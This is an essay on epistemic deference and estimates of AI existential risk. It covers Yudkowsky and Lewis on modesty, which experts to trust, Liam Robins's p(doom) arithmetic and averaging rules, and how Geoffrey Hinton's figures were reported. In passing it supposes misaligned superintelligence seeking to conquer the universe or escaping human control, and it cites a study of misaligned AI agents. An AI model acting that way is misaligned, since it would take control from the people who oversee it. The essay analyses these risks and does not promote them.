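Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. In one example, a person's doctor recommends eating less and exercising, while economics bloggers recommend an odd diet of flavourless, high-calorie food. Yudkowsky gives no general rule for siding with the doctor. He is arguing against a broader target than Lewis's essay, but a commenter on LessWrong worried readers would assume he was answering only the strong version of Lewis's view.

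Yudkowsky's main objection is that modest people ignore evidence. Many people think they reason unusually well, and most of them are wrong. As he describes it, a modest person notices that they belong to this group but disregards whatever sets them apart from the rest of it, such as years of practice at correcting particular biases.

He thinks the same method would make you doubt that you are awake. On his figures, about a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams, so you would have to put the chance that you are dreaming at about 33%. But you have plenty of evidence that you are awake, even though a dreamer might not notice that they lack it.

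Yudkowsky also asks why modest people do not believe in God, given that most people do. If they reply that most people are the wrong authority on this question, they have used their own judgement to choose an authority. He sees no principled reason why they may use their own judgement for that but he may not use his about physics.

Lewis's version holds up fairly well against the first objection because it gives more weight to more reliable people, so someone with a proven record of good judgement can count for more than average. Lewis has a credence of about 0.1 that God exists. Lewis mostly discounts the popularity of this belief because believers do not reach it independently, but gives some weight to the very able people who are religious. Lewis also accepts that nobody can start from pure deference, and that people need a few initial judgements of their own about whom to trust, which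 they can revise later.

Lewis and Yudkowsky still disagree about when people can trust their own judgment over that of experts. Lewis would ask the critic of a profession, "How are you better?" A critic who finds that ideology distorts economists' views must also show that it distorts the critic's own views less, and that the economists' greater knowledge does not make up for the difference. Lewis's impression, which is not based on a count, is that even the contrarians with the best reputations are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. Yudkowsky says he has not seen modest people outperform others.

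Yudkowsky defers to some people. He once spent about two months on a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, while his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. The script failed. Salamon had understood his reasons and still disagreed, and he became reluctant to overrule her when that happened. A rule of trusting whoever had the better public reputation would have favoured his approach over hers.

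That method needs feedback, and there is none for AI catastrophe. Nobody has a track record of correctly predicting human extinction, so people have to judge reliability some other way.

### Whose judgement of AI risk?

Lewis concedes that it can be hard to tell who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have said that nobody was about to make explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. Lewis suggests finding out whether such groups have talked and, if so, which one persuaded the other, or what a third party who heard both decided. If none of this helps, a modest person should have little confidence in any answer.

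AI researchers are one of at least three plausible groups of experts on AI risk. They know most about how the systems work, but the risk also depends on how companies and governments respond to warnings, which is not their subject. Lewis describes a similar gap in early predictions about space travel. Astronomers agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a rocket would need, but were not experts on whether anyone could produce it.

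It is also hard to find out what AI researchers would believe if they set aside other people's views. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Sempere wanted the independent impressions of people who work with the most advanced models. But these people may already have absorbed the concerns of AI safety specialists. If so, their agreement with the specialists is not independent evidence that the specialists are right.

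Safety specialists have spent the most time on the question, which would usually be a good reason to defer to them. Sempere objects that people select themselves into the field. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is below one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend a career dissenting.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 equally able people hear the case and 100 are convinced. Half of the convinced and 1% of the unconvinced go into the field. The field then has 50 members who believe the case and nine who don't, so about 85% of its specialists are believers, although only 10% of the people who heard the case were convinced.

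Like Grace, Sempere thinks that people have searched harder for reasons to worry than for reasons not to. Newcomers with doubts therefore meet people who have already prepared answers, and they lose the argument one by one even if their doubts would be strong when put together. But a member of Sempere's forecasting group pointed out that defenders of evolution also have better-prepared answers than creationists do, so this imbalance does not show that the better-defended view is wrong.

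One reader replied that people have been looking for arguments on both sides for a long time, and that the thousandth new argument is much less likely to matter than the tenth. The reader also thought that society pushes people to dismiss AI risk because it sounds like science fiction. These are fair points about the arguments, but they do less to answer the worry about who stays in the field and so gets counted as a specialist.

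Sempere was reacting largely to one circle of people between 2016 and 2019, and wanted to give weight to a gut feeling of unease as well as to reasons. Sempere still put the probability of doom at about 10%. Selection effects can be a reason to distrust an 80% estimate without being a reason to expect safety.

The EA Forum contributor bgarfinkel observes that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. When people first hear of such a risk, it can be reasonable for them to give it about a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe by default. If nobody can then study the risk well enough to raise or lower that estimate, people may keep saying 10%.

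Superforecasters did not select themselves for worrying about AI, and they have good records on short-range questions. They also tend to give much lower figures for AI risk than safety specialists do. But they badly underestimated recent progress in AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows. In 2022, they and a group of domain experts gave these probabilities to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

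| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That greatly overstates the evidence, because the superforecasters could have missed all four results through one error, which was expecting AI in general to improve more slowly than it did. The experts made the same error to a lesser degree.

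The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The misses are therefore a good reason to give superforecasters less weight on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to discount their views on whether it would then cause a catastrophe.

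The tournament's results also partly support Lewis, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But it did not beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends, so even a large group's consensus can be worse than a good base rate.

Each group knows about a different part of the problem, so a person can defer to different groups on different parts. Lewis considers a compromise in which people judge for themselves how the considerations fit together, but defer to others on how much each one should count. Someone using Carlsmith's premises could defer mainly to AI researchers on what people will be able to build, and to people who study governments on whether officials would act on warnings.

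The danger is that people can structure a question so that the relevant experts are people they already agree with. Lewis's example is a Christian who accepts that Jesus is unlikely to have risen from the dead *naturally*, but says the real question is whether he rose supernaturally. That makes the relevant experts philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God.

### Deferring at a discount

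In a comment on Sempere's post, a staff member at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, said they partly "defer at a discount" to people who know a great deal about AI and think the risk is high. The staff member finds these people's arguments fairly persuasive and reaches a probability lower than theirs but still substantial, then lowers it again because of worries like Sempere's, ending up near 5%.

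Discounting for selection is sensible, but it is easy to do it twice. If you think you have heard a lopsided set of arguments, you should lower your independent impression, because the problem is with your own evidence. If you think sceptics tend to leave the field, you should give less weight to the consensus of those who remain. But if you have already lowered your independent impression because the arguments were lopsided, you should not lower your all-things-considered credence again for the same reason.

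The commenter worried that discounting probably encourages specialists in the San Francisco Bay Area to state more and more extreme figures. Suppose readers halve every estimate. A specialist who believes 40% and wants readers to believe it too has to say 80%. If readers notice this and divide by four instead, a specialist who honestly says 40% will bring them to only 10%, and one who claims to be certain will bring them to only 25%.

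Another reader agreed that the incentive could exist but did not see anyone acting on it, and neither reader offered data. Readers can weaken the incentive by giving more weight to premises they can check than to a bare overall credence, and by deciding how much to discount someone's credence before they hear it.

A third commenter suspected that many people say 5% only because they cannot rule out a catastrophe, and asked why they had chosen 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000. Someone who adopts a lowered version of another person's estimate should be able to answer by saying whose estimate they started from, roughly how much they lowered it, and why.

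### Settling on a weight

Following Elga, you can imagine, before you see a group's estimate of AI risk, that you disagree with them, and ask how often you would expect them to be closer to the truth. If the answer is three times out of four, their estimate should count for much more than yours, however strange it turns out to be.

How much weight you give someone's beliefs about AI risk should depend on something other than AI risk. Sempere once met someone who gave a 96% chance of AI doom by 2070 and was poorly calibrated on a general test, meaning that their stated probabilities did not match how often they were right. The test result is a legitimate reason to give that person less weight, but the 96% is not if your only objection is that you think the risk is lower.

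If people leave a group when they stop being convinced, agreement among those who stay is weak evidence. You can learn more from former members, and from people who studied the question because someone asked them to rather than because it already worried them.

If you have an argument that the group has not considered, Lewis advises adopting the credence you think they would have after hearing it, allowing for people's tendency to overrate their own ideas. A contrarian and a sceptic could test the argument's persuasiveness with a bet, an idea Lewis credits to Pablo Stafforini. They hire an expert to read the argument, and the sceptic pays the fee if the expert's view moves substantially towards the contrarian's. Otherwise, the contrarian pays.

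You can also imagine that the same people, with the same records, had given a figure on the other side of yours, such as 50% instead of 1% when you put the risk at 10%. If you would then trust them more or less, your view of the risk is affecting your view of their reliability.

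## Turning a weight into a number, and why the gap can be tenfold

After deciding how much weight to give other people's estimates, you still need a rule for combining their number with yours, and the choice of rule can change the answer more than threefold. Liam Robins, a mathematics student, published his calculations in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025) and repeated the exercise a year later with a different rule. In the revised version of the 2025 post, he calculated 37.5% and reported 3.38%. In 2026, he calculated 42.22% and reported 17.42%.

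### Eleven claims and a flowchart

Robins used a list of eleven claims that contradict the case for doom. The list is by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk and calls it the Doom Train. Shapira thinks anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of the claims. Robins merged two of them and gave no number to the last, that worrying about doom is bad reasoning. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks.

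| Claim | 12 June 2025 | Revised, June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will not arrive by 2040 | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| People will stop a misaligned AI in time (two claims merged) | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
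| People can align superintelligence if they try | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Aligned superintelligence will bring peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Model output** | 30.63% | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| **Reported p(doom)** | 2.76% | 3.38% | 17.42% |

The first two columns show why the 2025 post has two titles. Robins told Shapira in the interview *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* that, after reading a paper by the AI company Anthropic on misaligned AI agents, he had halved his credence that AI wouldn't try to conquer the universe. That raised his model's output to 37.5%. He updated the post on his own site to 3.38%, while the copy on the EA Forum kept the original 2.76%.

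The 2026 figure of 42.22% is the sum of the probabilities of two routes to doom. On the first, a hostile superintelligence arrives and people neither stop it nor are spared. The probability of this route is the product of the chances that the relevant claims are false, 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.99, or 32.9%. On the second, superintelligence arrives and isn't a hostile threat, but people still don't get peace. Robins gives a 46.6% probability to a superintelligence that isn't a hostile threat and, in that case, a one-in-five chance that people don't get peace, which adds 9.3 percentage points.

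Shapira warned that he hadn't defined the claims carefully enough for anyone to multiply them as if they were independent. Robins's 42.22% has four digits because he showed his arithmetic, but he doesn't know the risk that precisely. In the interview, he put his 95% error bars at roughly 0.1% to 80% or 90%.

### The discounts of 2025

Robins thought 37.5% was far too high, so he multiplied it by three numbers that he called Bayes factors:

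- 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom had failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters thought humanity would probably be fine
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior government officials seemed to think so too

The factors multiply to 0.09, and 0.09 × 37.5% is 3.38%. His odds fell from 0.6 to 0.035, a factor of about 17.

Only the discounts for superforecasters and insiders are deference. The record of failed predictions is a reference class, so it belongs in his independent impression, which by his method was about 28%. He told Shapira he would say 38% "in a room by myself", with no other people and no record of history. Because that figure leaves out the historical record, it is his model output rather than his independent impression. Deference accounts for the fall from 28% to 3.38%, a little more than eightfold.

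Shapira objected to the reference class. If humanity were going to die out in 2027, people in 2025 would still observe that it had never died out before, so that observation can't distinguish a doomed world from a safe one. Robins agreed that this wasn't proper Bayesian reasoning, and by 2026 he had dropped the discount. But the objection doesn't apply to the Malthusians on his original list, or to the people who thought global totalitarianism was inevitable, because if they had been right, there would have been survivors to notice. Their failed predictions are some evidence about how far to trust predictions of disaster.

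He gave a better reason for dropping it in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026). Most failed prophecies came from zealots and cranks, whereas leading AI researchers are warning about their own field. Nuclear weapons were the only other case he could think of in which leading experts had said innovations in their field might cause human extinction. One previous case is too few to support much of an adjustment in either direction.

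For the discount based on insiders, Robins had to infer what they believed from what they did. He argued in 2025 that if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI to kill his child, he would "pull the plug". A government official replied that Robins greatly overestimated what top officials know about emerging risks, and advised him to leave officials out. Robins later did so, and left out the developers too. He reasoned that developers might think the benefits justify the risk, or might want to stop but be unable to while their competitors carry on. In either case, their decision to keep building is weak evidence of their credence in doom.

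Robins also mistakenly multiplied his probability by the Bayes factor instead of multiplying his odds. Multiplying his odds of 0.6 by 0.09 would have given him a probability of 5.1% instead of 3.38%. The mistake matters much more at high probabilities. If someone started at 99%, his method would take them to 8.9%, but Bayes' rule would take them only to 90%. As one commenter pointed out, his method could never have produced more than 9%, whatever he thought about the eleven claims.

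During the interview, Shapira talked Robins into weakening the factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his discounted estimate from 3% to 8% without changing his model's output. Shapira had earlier found it interesting that the original result matched Robins's gut feeling of about 3%. Robins acknowledged that this could look like motivated reasoning. He had put the risk at 1% to 5% before writing the post, but he thought the factors described considerations that had already been shaping his intuition. He may be right, but people who adjust their discounts until the answer feels right end up reporting their gut feeling.

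### What changed in 2026

In 2026 Robins dropped two of the discounts and gave superforecasters a *linear* weight of 60%, meaning he took a weighted average of their probability and his. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, from a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). His new credence was 0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42%.

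Robins himself says that most of the rise from 3.38% came from the change of method. If he had applied all three old factors to 42.22%, he would have reported 3.8%. Dropping the discounts for failed predictions and for insiders raises this to 8.4%. The remaining factor of 0.2 is the same as giving 80% weight to a group that puts the risk at zero. Replacing that zero with 0.88% gives 9.1%, and then cutting that group's weight to 60% gives 17.42%.

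In this order, his new views on the claims account for less than half a percentage point of a 14-point rise. If he had changed the method first and the claims last, those views would account for about two points. Robins had mostly changed his mind about how to defer, but a reader who saw only the two headlines might think that a year of AI news had made him five times as worried.

### The same weight under a different rule

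Robins called his 60% largely arbitrary, and noted that he could have adjusted his probability logarithmically instead, which means averaging log-odds. The natural log-odds of 42.22% are −0.31 and those of 0.88% are −4.72. With the same weights, the average is 0.4 × (−0.31) + 0.6 × (−4.72) = −2.96, which is a probability of 4.9%. Changing only the averaging rule therefore changes the result by a factor of 3.5.

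Changing the number being averaged in also affects the results of the two rules very differently. The survey gave medians for three dates, and the last row below adds an invented figure of one in a million.

| Figure given 60% weight | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (superforecasters, by 2100) | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| 0.88% (superforecasters, by 2050) | 17.4% | 4.9% |
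| 0.1% (superforecasters, by 2030) | 16.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.0001% (invented) | 16.9% | 0.02% |

When Robins averages probabilities, it hardly matters how low the superforecasters' figure is, because he keeps 40% of his own number, which is 16.9%, and their figure can only add to that. When he averages log-odds, each further tenfold drop in their figure cuts the result to about a quarter of what it was.

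Averaging probabilities makes sense if you think one party is right but don't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability is 5.5%. Averaging the log odds would give 3.2%, as if the 1% were evidence against the 10% even when the expert who said 10% is right.

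Robins reasoned roughly that he should defer to superforecasters almost completely if they were perfectly calibrated, and much less if they tended to neglect AI risk. But even if they are wrong, he could be wrong too. If he gave 60% of the weight to their figure, 20% to his own, and 20% to a third view that the risk is 10%, his credence would be 11%.

Averaging log-odds is more natural if both parties have looked at much the same evidence and each has somewhat misjudged its strength. On this scale, going from 1% to 0.1% takes about as much evidence as going from 10% to 1%, so a very low figure pulls the average down a lot. That is reasonable if the person who gives the figure has strong evidence, but not if they have trusted an argument without allowing for the chance that it is wrong, because their overconfidence then counts as knowledge. An estimate of exactly zero would make the average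 zero, however little weight it got.

### Treating a belief as evidence

A Bayes factor adjusts differently, by treating the superforecasters' answer as an observation, like a medical test result. You need to know how likely they would be to give such a low figure if no catastrophe were coming, and how likely if one were. Robins decided he couldn't simply assign a factor, because Bayes' theorem doesn't determine those likelihoods.

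Suppose superforecasters would give a figure this low 90% of the time if no catastrophe were coming. Then Robins is right to move from 42.22% to 17.42% if they would also give such a figure 26% of the time when a catastrophe was coming. Moving to 4.9% would be right only if they would do so just 6% of the time. If they would do so half the time, Robins should fall only to 29%. Superforecasters' record of underestimating AI progress makes 6% look too low, but it isn't enough to determine the right number.

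This way of putting it is easier to argue about than a weight. Robins and a critic can't look up whether superforecasters deserve a weight of 60% or 80%, but if they disagreed about how often good forecasters overlook an unprecedented disaster, they could look for cases.

It also shows why other people's opinions should sometimes change a credence drastically. Shapira would have preferred no separate step for those opinions, with every consideration made a stop on the Doom Train. Robins answered with the example of a person who is 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. On learning that experts overwhelmingly think they are safe, this person should drop below 10%, however convincing their own reasoning seems. Their odds would fall from 99 to 1/9, so the consensus has to be almost 900 times as likely if vaccines are safe as if they are dangerous. That ratio may be reasonable for doctors who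 have studied how vaccines affected large numbers of people, but superforecasters have no such data on superintelligence, and Robins's factor for them in 2025 corresponds to a ratio of only five.

Multiplying separate Bayes factors is also valid only if each observation adds something new. Robins counted the calm of superforecasters and the calm of AI developers as two pieces of evidence. If superforecasters gave low figures partly because developers seemed unworried, he counted some of the developers' calm twice and should have used a factor closer to 1 for the developers.

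### Whether both numbers are about the same event

These rules assume that the two numbers are probabilities of the same thing, but in Robins's case they weren't. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That threshold is easier to meet than extinction, but it doesn't cover everything Robins counted as doom. In his model, 9.3 percentage points come from futures where superintelligence isn't hostile but people still don't get peace. His 2025 examples of such futures included oppressive regimes, which can last a very long time without killing a tenth of humanity. The survey would also count a disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to recover, which might not be doom.

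If the superforecasters' answer bears only on the hostile route, Robins should average 0.88% with 32.9%, which gives 13.7%. He should then add back the 9.3 points for the futures they haven't given an opinion on, for a total of 23%. Some of those futures could involve wars that kill a great many people, so the right answer for him is probably between 17% and 23%, and matching the questions properly would make him more worried.

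The mismatch was worse in 2025. Robins quoted a superforecaster average of 0.12% from the study described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The organisers brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The 0.12% came from the "skeptical" group, who were mainly superforecasters, while the "concerned" group gave 20%. One of Robins's readers objected that the organisers had sought out sceptical forecasters, so the result was weak evidence of what a random group of superforecasters would think.

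The sceptics were also estimating a narrower event over a longer period. Doom in Robins's sense had to happen by 2040. The sceptics' deadline was 2100, but the event had to be extinction or a million-year collapse with fewer than a million people left or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Another reader pointed out that AI could seize all power and still keep more than a million people alive. Peter Wildeford, who had taken part in the study, put his own p(doom) at 20% to 30% and his probability of literal extinction below 5%, a more than fourfold difference that involved no deference.

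### When the gap reaches tenfold

A weighted average lies between the numbers that go into it, so averaging can't reduce your figure to a tenth of its value unless the other party's is lower still. Robins, at 42.22%, and the superforecasters, at 0.88%, were far enough apart for a tenfold drop, but the weight he would have to give their figure depends on the averaging rule. He would need to give it 92% if he averaged probabilities, but only 64% if he averaged log-odds.

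Averaging your probability with another party's can't cut yours tenfold unless theirs gets at least 90% of the weight, because the average can't fall below your own number times its weight. A Bayes factor can cut it tenfold from any starting point, but people who start higher need stronger evidence. Going from 1% to 0.1% requires an observation about ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The ratio has to be about 17 to go from 42.22% to 4.2%, and 91 to go from 90% to 9%.

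Several moderate discounts can combine into a large one. None of Robins's factors in 2025 cut his estimate by more than a factor of five, but together they cut it by a factor of eleven. This is the easiest way to produce a large gap by accident, since each discount seems reasonable and nobody has to defend the total. With a tenfold gap, it is worth asking how many separate adjustments went into it, whether any used the same evidence twice, and whether some corrected the person's own argument rather than deferring to others.

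Deference can also raise a credence tenfold, and if people average probabilities, this takes much less deference than lowering it tenfold. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and gives 10% of the weight to a colleague who says 10%. The sceptic's credence rises elevenfold, to 1.1%, whereas averaging log-odds would raise it only to 0.16%. If the colleague gives the sceptic the same 10% of the weight, the colleague's credence falls from 10% to 9%.

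## Saying which number you are giving, and reading other people's

### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize later that year for his work on neural networks, took questions at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. He said he actually thought the existential risk from AI was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people think it is lower. He added that a figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10% to 20%.

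His independent impression was therefore above 50%, and 10% to 20% looks like his all-things-considered credence. Moving that far takes a lot of deference. Suppose his own figure was 50% and the people he knows averaged 5%. A weighted average falls between 10% and 20% only if he gives his own figure between a ninth and a third of the weight. If his own figure was higher, he gave it even less weight.

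Journalists have kept repeating the lower figure but have attached it to different events. After Hinton's BBC interview in December 2024, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. Readers of that headline would have thought Hinton had become more worried, but he had given METR the same range six months earlier. When CBS interviewed him in April 2025, TechSpot reported a 10% to 20% chance that AI would eventually take control away from humans. This version has no deadline, and people could lose control without dying out.

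Reporters sometimes led with topics other than the risk of extinction. After Hinton appeared on CNN in December 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* (Ma, 2025) led with his forecast that AI would replace more workers. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy* led with his criticism of the US president for resisting regulation.

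In September 2026 the BBC programme Newsnight asked Hinton about a warning from inside the AI company Anthropic that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that Hinton replied that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate, that nobody knows how to make a sensible one, and that it would be silly to say 1%. He had once thought a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be ten or less.

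Hinton's estimate may have risen even though he gave the familiar figure of 10%. If he accepted the ten-year deadline in the question, and the danger stayed the same for two more decades, the risk over thirty years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. That is above the range The Guardian had reported for thirty years.

Later that month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked predictions of AI doom as "hurtful" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin 2026) described Hinton's answer in October and still gave his estimate as 10% to 20%, now "in the coming decades". Hinton said he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

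That is the latest figure attached to his name. In November, Kennedy (2026) asked him in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* whether AI might exterminate humanity, and he replied that there was "a significant chance". Someone who read only the later reports could not tell that he had given METR a second number, or that the lower one took other people's opinions into account.

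### What people give by default

There is little evidence about which number most people give. The LessWrong user who asked readers for both their "inside view" and their "betting odds" got only one answer, from the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Shah said he gives independent impressions and that his all-things-considered belief was pretty similar, but he didn't provide a figure for either.

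Shah's independent impression and all-things-considered credence might be close because he reasoned his way to roughly what the people he trusts believe, so deferring to them would hardly change his estimate. Or he might disagree with them but give their opinions little weight. A listener who wants to combine his view with theirs would need to know which.

Shah and Hinton have opposite habits, so neither's habit shows which kind of number other people are giving. A volunteer-edited online list of well-known people's p(doom) values had 39 entries in December 2026, ranging from 0% to more than 99.9%. Only Hinton's entry gives both an independent impression and an all-things-considered credence. The other 38 aren't labelled as either, so a reader who ranks these people by how worried they are may be comparing one person's independent impression with another's all-things-considered credence.

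Even people who work out both numbers tend to publicise only one. Robins published both of his, but put only the lower one in his title. In the comments on Gertler's *EA Concepts*, one reader wrote that people widely agree they should share their impressions first but rarely do, and someone replied, agreeing that doing so was "definitely rare".

### Why give your own impression

In *Independent impressions*, Aird recommends that people keep track of their independent impressions separately from what they believe overall, and make clear which of the two they are reporting. Aird also says they should feel comfortable reporting an impression even when they know that people with more expertise disagree.

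Aird's main reason is to avoid information cascades, and Gertler's post gives a small example of how one starts. Aaron and Max are equally good at forecasting the weather. Aaron thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and says so. Max had thought 80%, so he averages the two to get 70%. When Aaron asks for his view, Max says 70%. Aaron averages that with his own 60% and gets 65%.

Both friends meant to give each other's views equal weight, but Aaron has moved only a quarter of the way towards Max's original view, because the figure Max gave him was already half Aaron's own opinion. If they kept trading updated figures and averaging, they would settle at about 66.7%, which gives Aaron twice as much weight as Max because he spoke first. If Max had said "I thought 80% before you told me yours", they would both have stopped at 70%.

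A label would have worked nearly as well. If Max says that his 70% is halfway between his own view and Aaron's 60%, Aaron can work out that Max's own view is 80%. Nobody can work out Hinton's own figure from his 10% to 20%, because he didn't say what the people he knows believe or how much weight he gave their views, so he had to state it separately.

Aird also worries that a community whose members never report their impressions will become too certain and too uniform. Suppose five researchers reason their way to a 2% risk from AI and five others to 40%. All ten know this, and each gives 90% of the weight to the group's average of 21%. If they report only what they now believe, five will say 19% and five will say 23%. The average is still 21%, but an outsider would see ten experts in close agreement. The outsider would not know that half of them find the argument for catastrophe unconvincing,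 and so would have no reason to check which half had made a mistake.

One commenter on Aird's post went further, suggesting that people who contribute to a community mainly through their opinions should make a habit of focusing on how things work and, to some extent, ignoring what others think. This would make their beliefs less useful for their own decisions but their opinions more useful to everyone else. Fund managers would do better with a different habit because they have to act on their beliefs.

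Few people should make this sacrifice, because someone who keeps two numbers can share their independent impression and act on their all-things-considered credence. They have to choose which one to protect only if they can't tell the two apart.

### When a listener needs the other number

An impression can mislead people who take it for a settled belief. If Hinton had told newspapers only that he thought the risk was more than 50%, most readers would have assumed that he believed this after considering everything, including the views of the many able people who disagree with him. Some would have adopted his figure, and so given those people's views no weight.

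Which number to give therefore depends on what the listener will do with it. A listener who is collecting several people's views to weigh against each other needs each person's independent impression, while one who will simply adopt the speaker's view needs the all-things-considered credence. A reader of Aird's post gave the example of taking medicine for a minor ailment on a doctor's advice without checking the doctor's reasoning. A private theory that the doctor's colleagues reject would not help that patient, unless the doctor also said that the colleagues disagree.

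Aird agreed that the right choice depends on the context, and wanted people to be willing to report either number as long as they said which one it was. People in a research discussion can ask each other follow-up questions, but newspaper readers can't, and a short quotation rarely has room for a label.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger gave this as his own view, which could mean either his independent impression or his all-things-considered credence.

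Inside an AI lab, according to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public heard it more as they would hear an airline safety chief announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The researchers had probably heard dozens of other estimates to compare it with, while most of the public had heard very few. People speaking to an audience that has heard few other estimates should at least state what they believe overall, even if they also give their own impression.

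A listener may also make the opposite mistake and take an all-things-considered credence for an independent impression. They may then discount it because other experts disagree, even though the speaker has already adjusted for that disagreement.

### Deference and shading

People also lower their public figures for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. Someone who *shades* a number gives a lower one than they believe, usually because they fear that the real one would make them look foolish or alarmist. This is different from deferring, which changes the belief itself, so someone who defers would write down the same figure even if nobody else would ever read it.

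Hinton said at METR that he doesn't mention a 50% risk "because there are other people who think it's less", which could mean that he is deferring to those people or avoiding an argument with them. But he then described the lower range, 10% to 20%, as taking their opinions into account. That is a reason to believe the range as well as to say it, so deference is the better reading. If that reading is wrong, he believes the higher figure, and 10% to 20% is not his credence.

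In 2021 a commenter on Carlsmith's draft report complained that effective altruists had a record of low-balling AI risk in public. One example was from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, gave "at least 10%" as the chance of transformative AI within twenty years. A lower bound can be honest and enough to justify the decision at hand. But readers never learn the actual estimate, and they remember the bound instead.

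The commenter's other example was a 2017 summary in which 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at 1% to 10%. The commenter had concluded from private correspondence that year that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk of a lasting catastrophe from unsolved technical problems above 10%. If so, 80,000 Hours had published a range that excluded the view of most specialists, without telling readers that it disagreed with them. The commenter thought the difficulty of forecasting AI was a reason for a wider range, and compared the pattern to experts playing down their worries early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

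Others disputed the evidence. One reader doubted the 80% claim and offered to bet on an updated version of it. Carlsmith replied that the claim was in some tension with what he had heard from specialists he consulted. Another reader pointed out that 80,000 Hours could reasonably have believed a lower number than the specialists did, to correct for the self-selection that Sempere also describes. If so, the range was an honest belief, reached by deferring to the specialists with a downward adjustment, and the only fault was not explaining it.

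A third reader noticed that the two sides disagreed in the direction their biases would predict. Low estimates protect a person's or an organisation's credibility, while the safety field selects for people who are very worried. This makes each group's numbers a little suspect, but we can't conclude from it that any particular person stated a number they didn't believe.

Evidence of shading would have to come from what the same people say in private. Coxon claims in the resignation post, which 凤凰网 quotes, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the media to sound rational but express fear in private. This is one person's account, and people who express fear in private don't necessarily give a higher probability than they do in public. Axios reported that many people who saw Hubinger's post suspected shading in the opposite direction and took it for fear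 marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

Carlsmith's reply to the complaint is a good rule for anyone who publishes a figure. He distinguished a best guess from the estimates to focus on when being cautious. Some people give a low number to avoid seeming alarmist, and others give a high one to be safe. He tried to do neither, but admitted that biases in both directions are hard to eliminate.

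Shading a reported number does more damage when other people defer to it. Suppose ten researchers each believe the risk is 20%, but each says 10% because they think their colleagues would find 20% embarrassing. An eleventh researcher who defers to them will move towards 10%, a number that none of them believes. Each of the ten will also go on thinking that nobody else believes 20%.

### Reading an unlabelled figure

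Most published figures are unlabelled, but a reader can often narrow down what they mean. The entries in the online list of p(doom) values show what to check.

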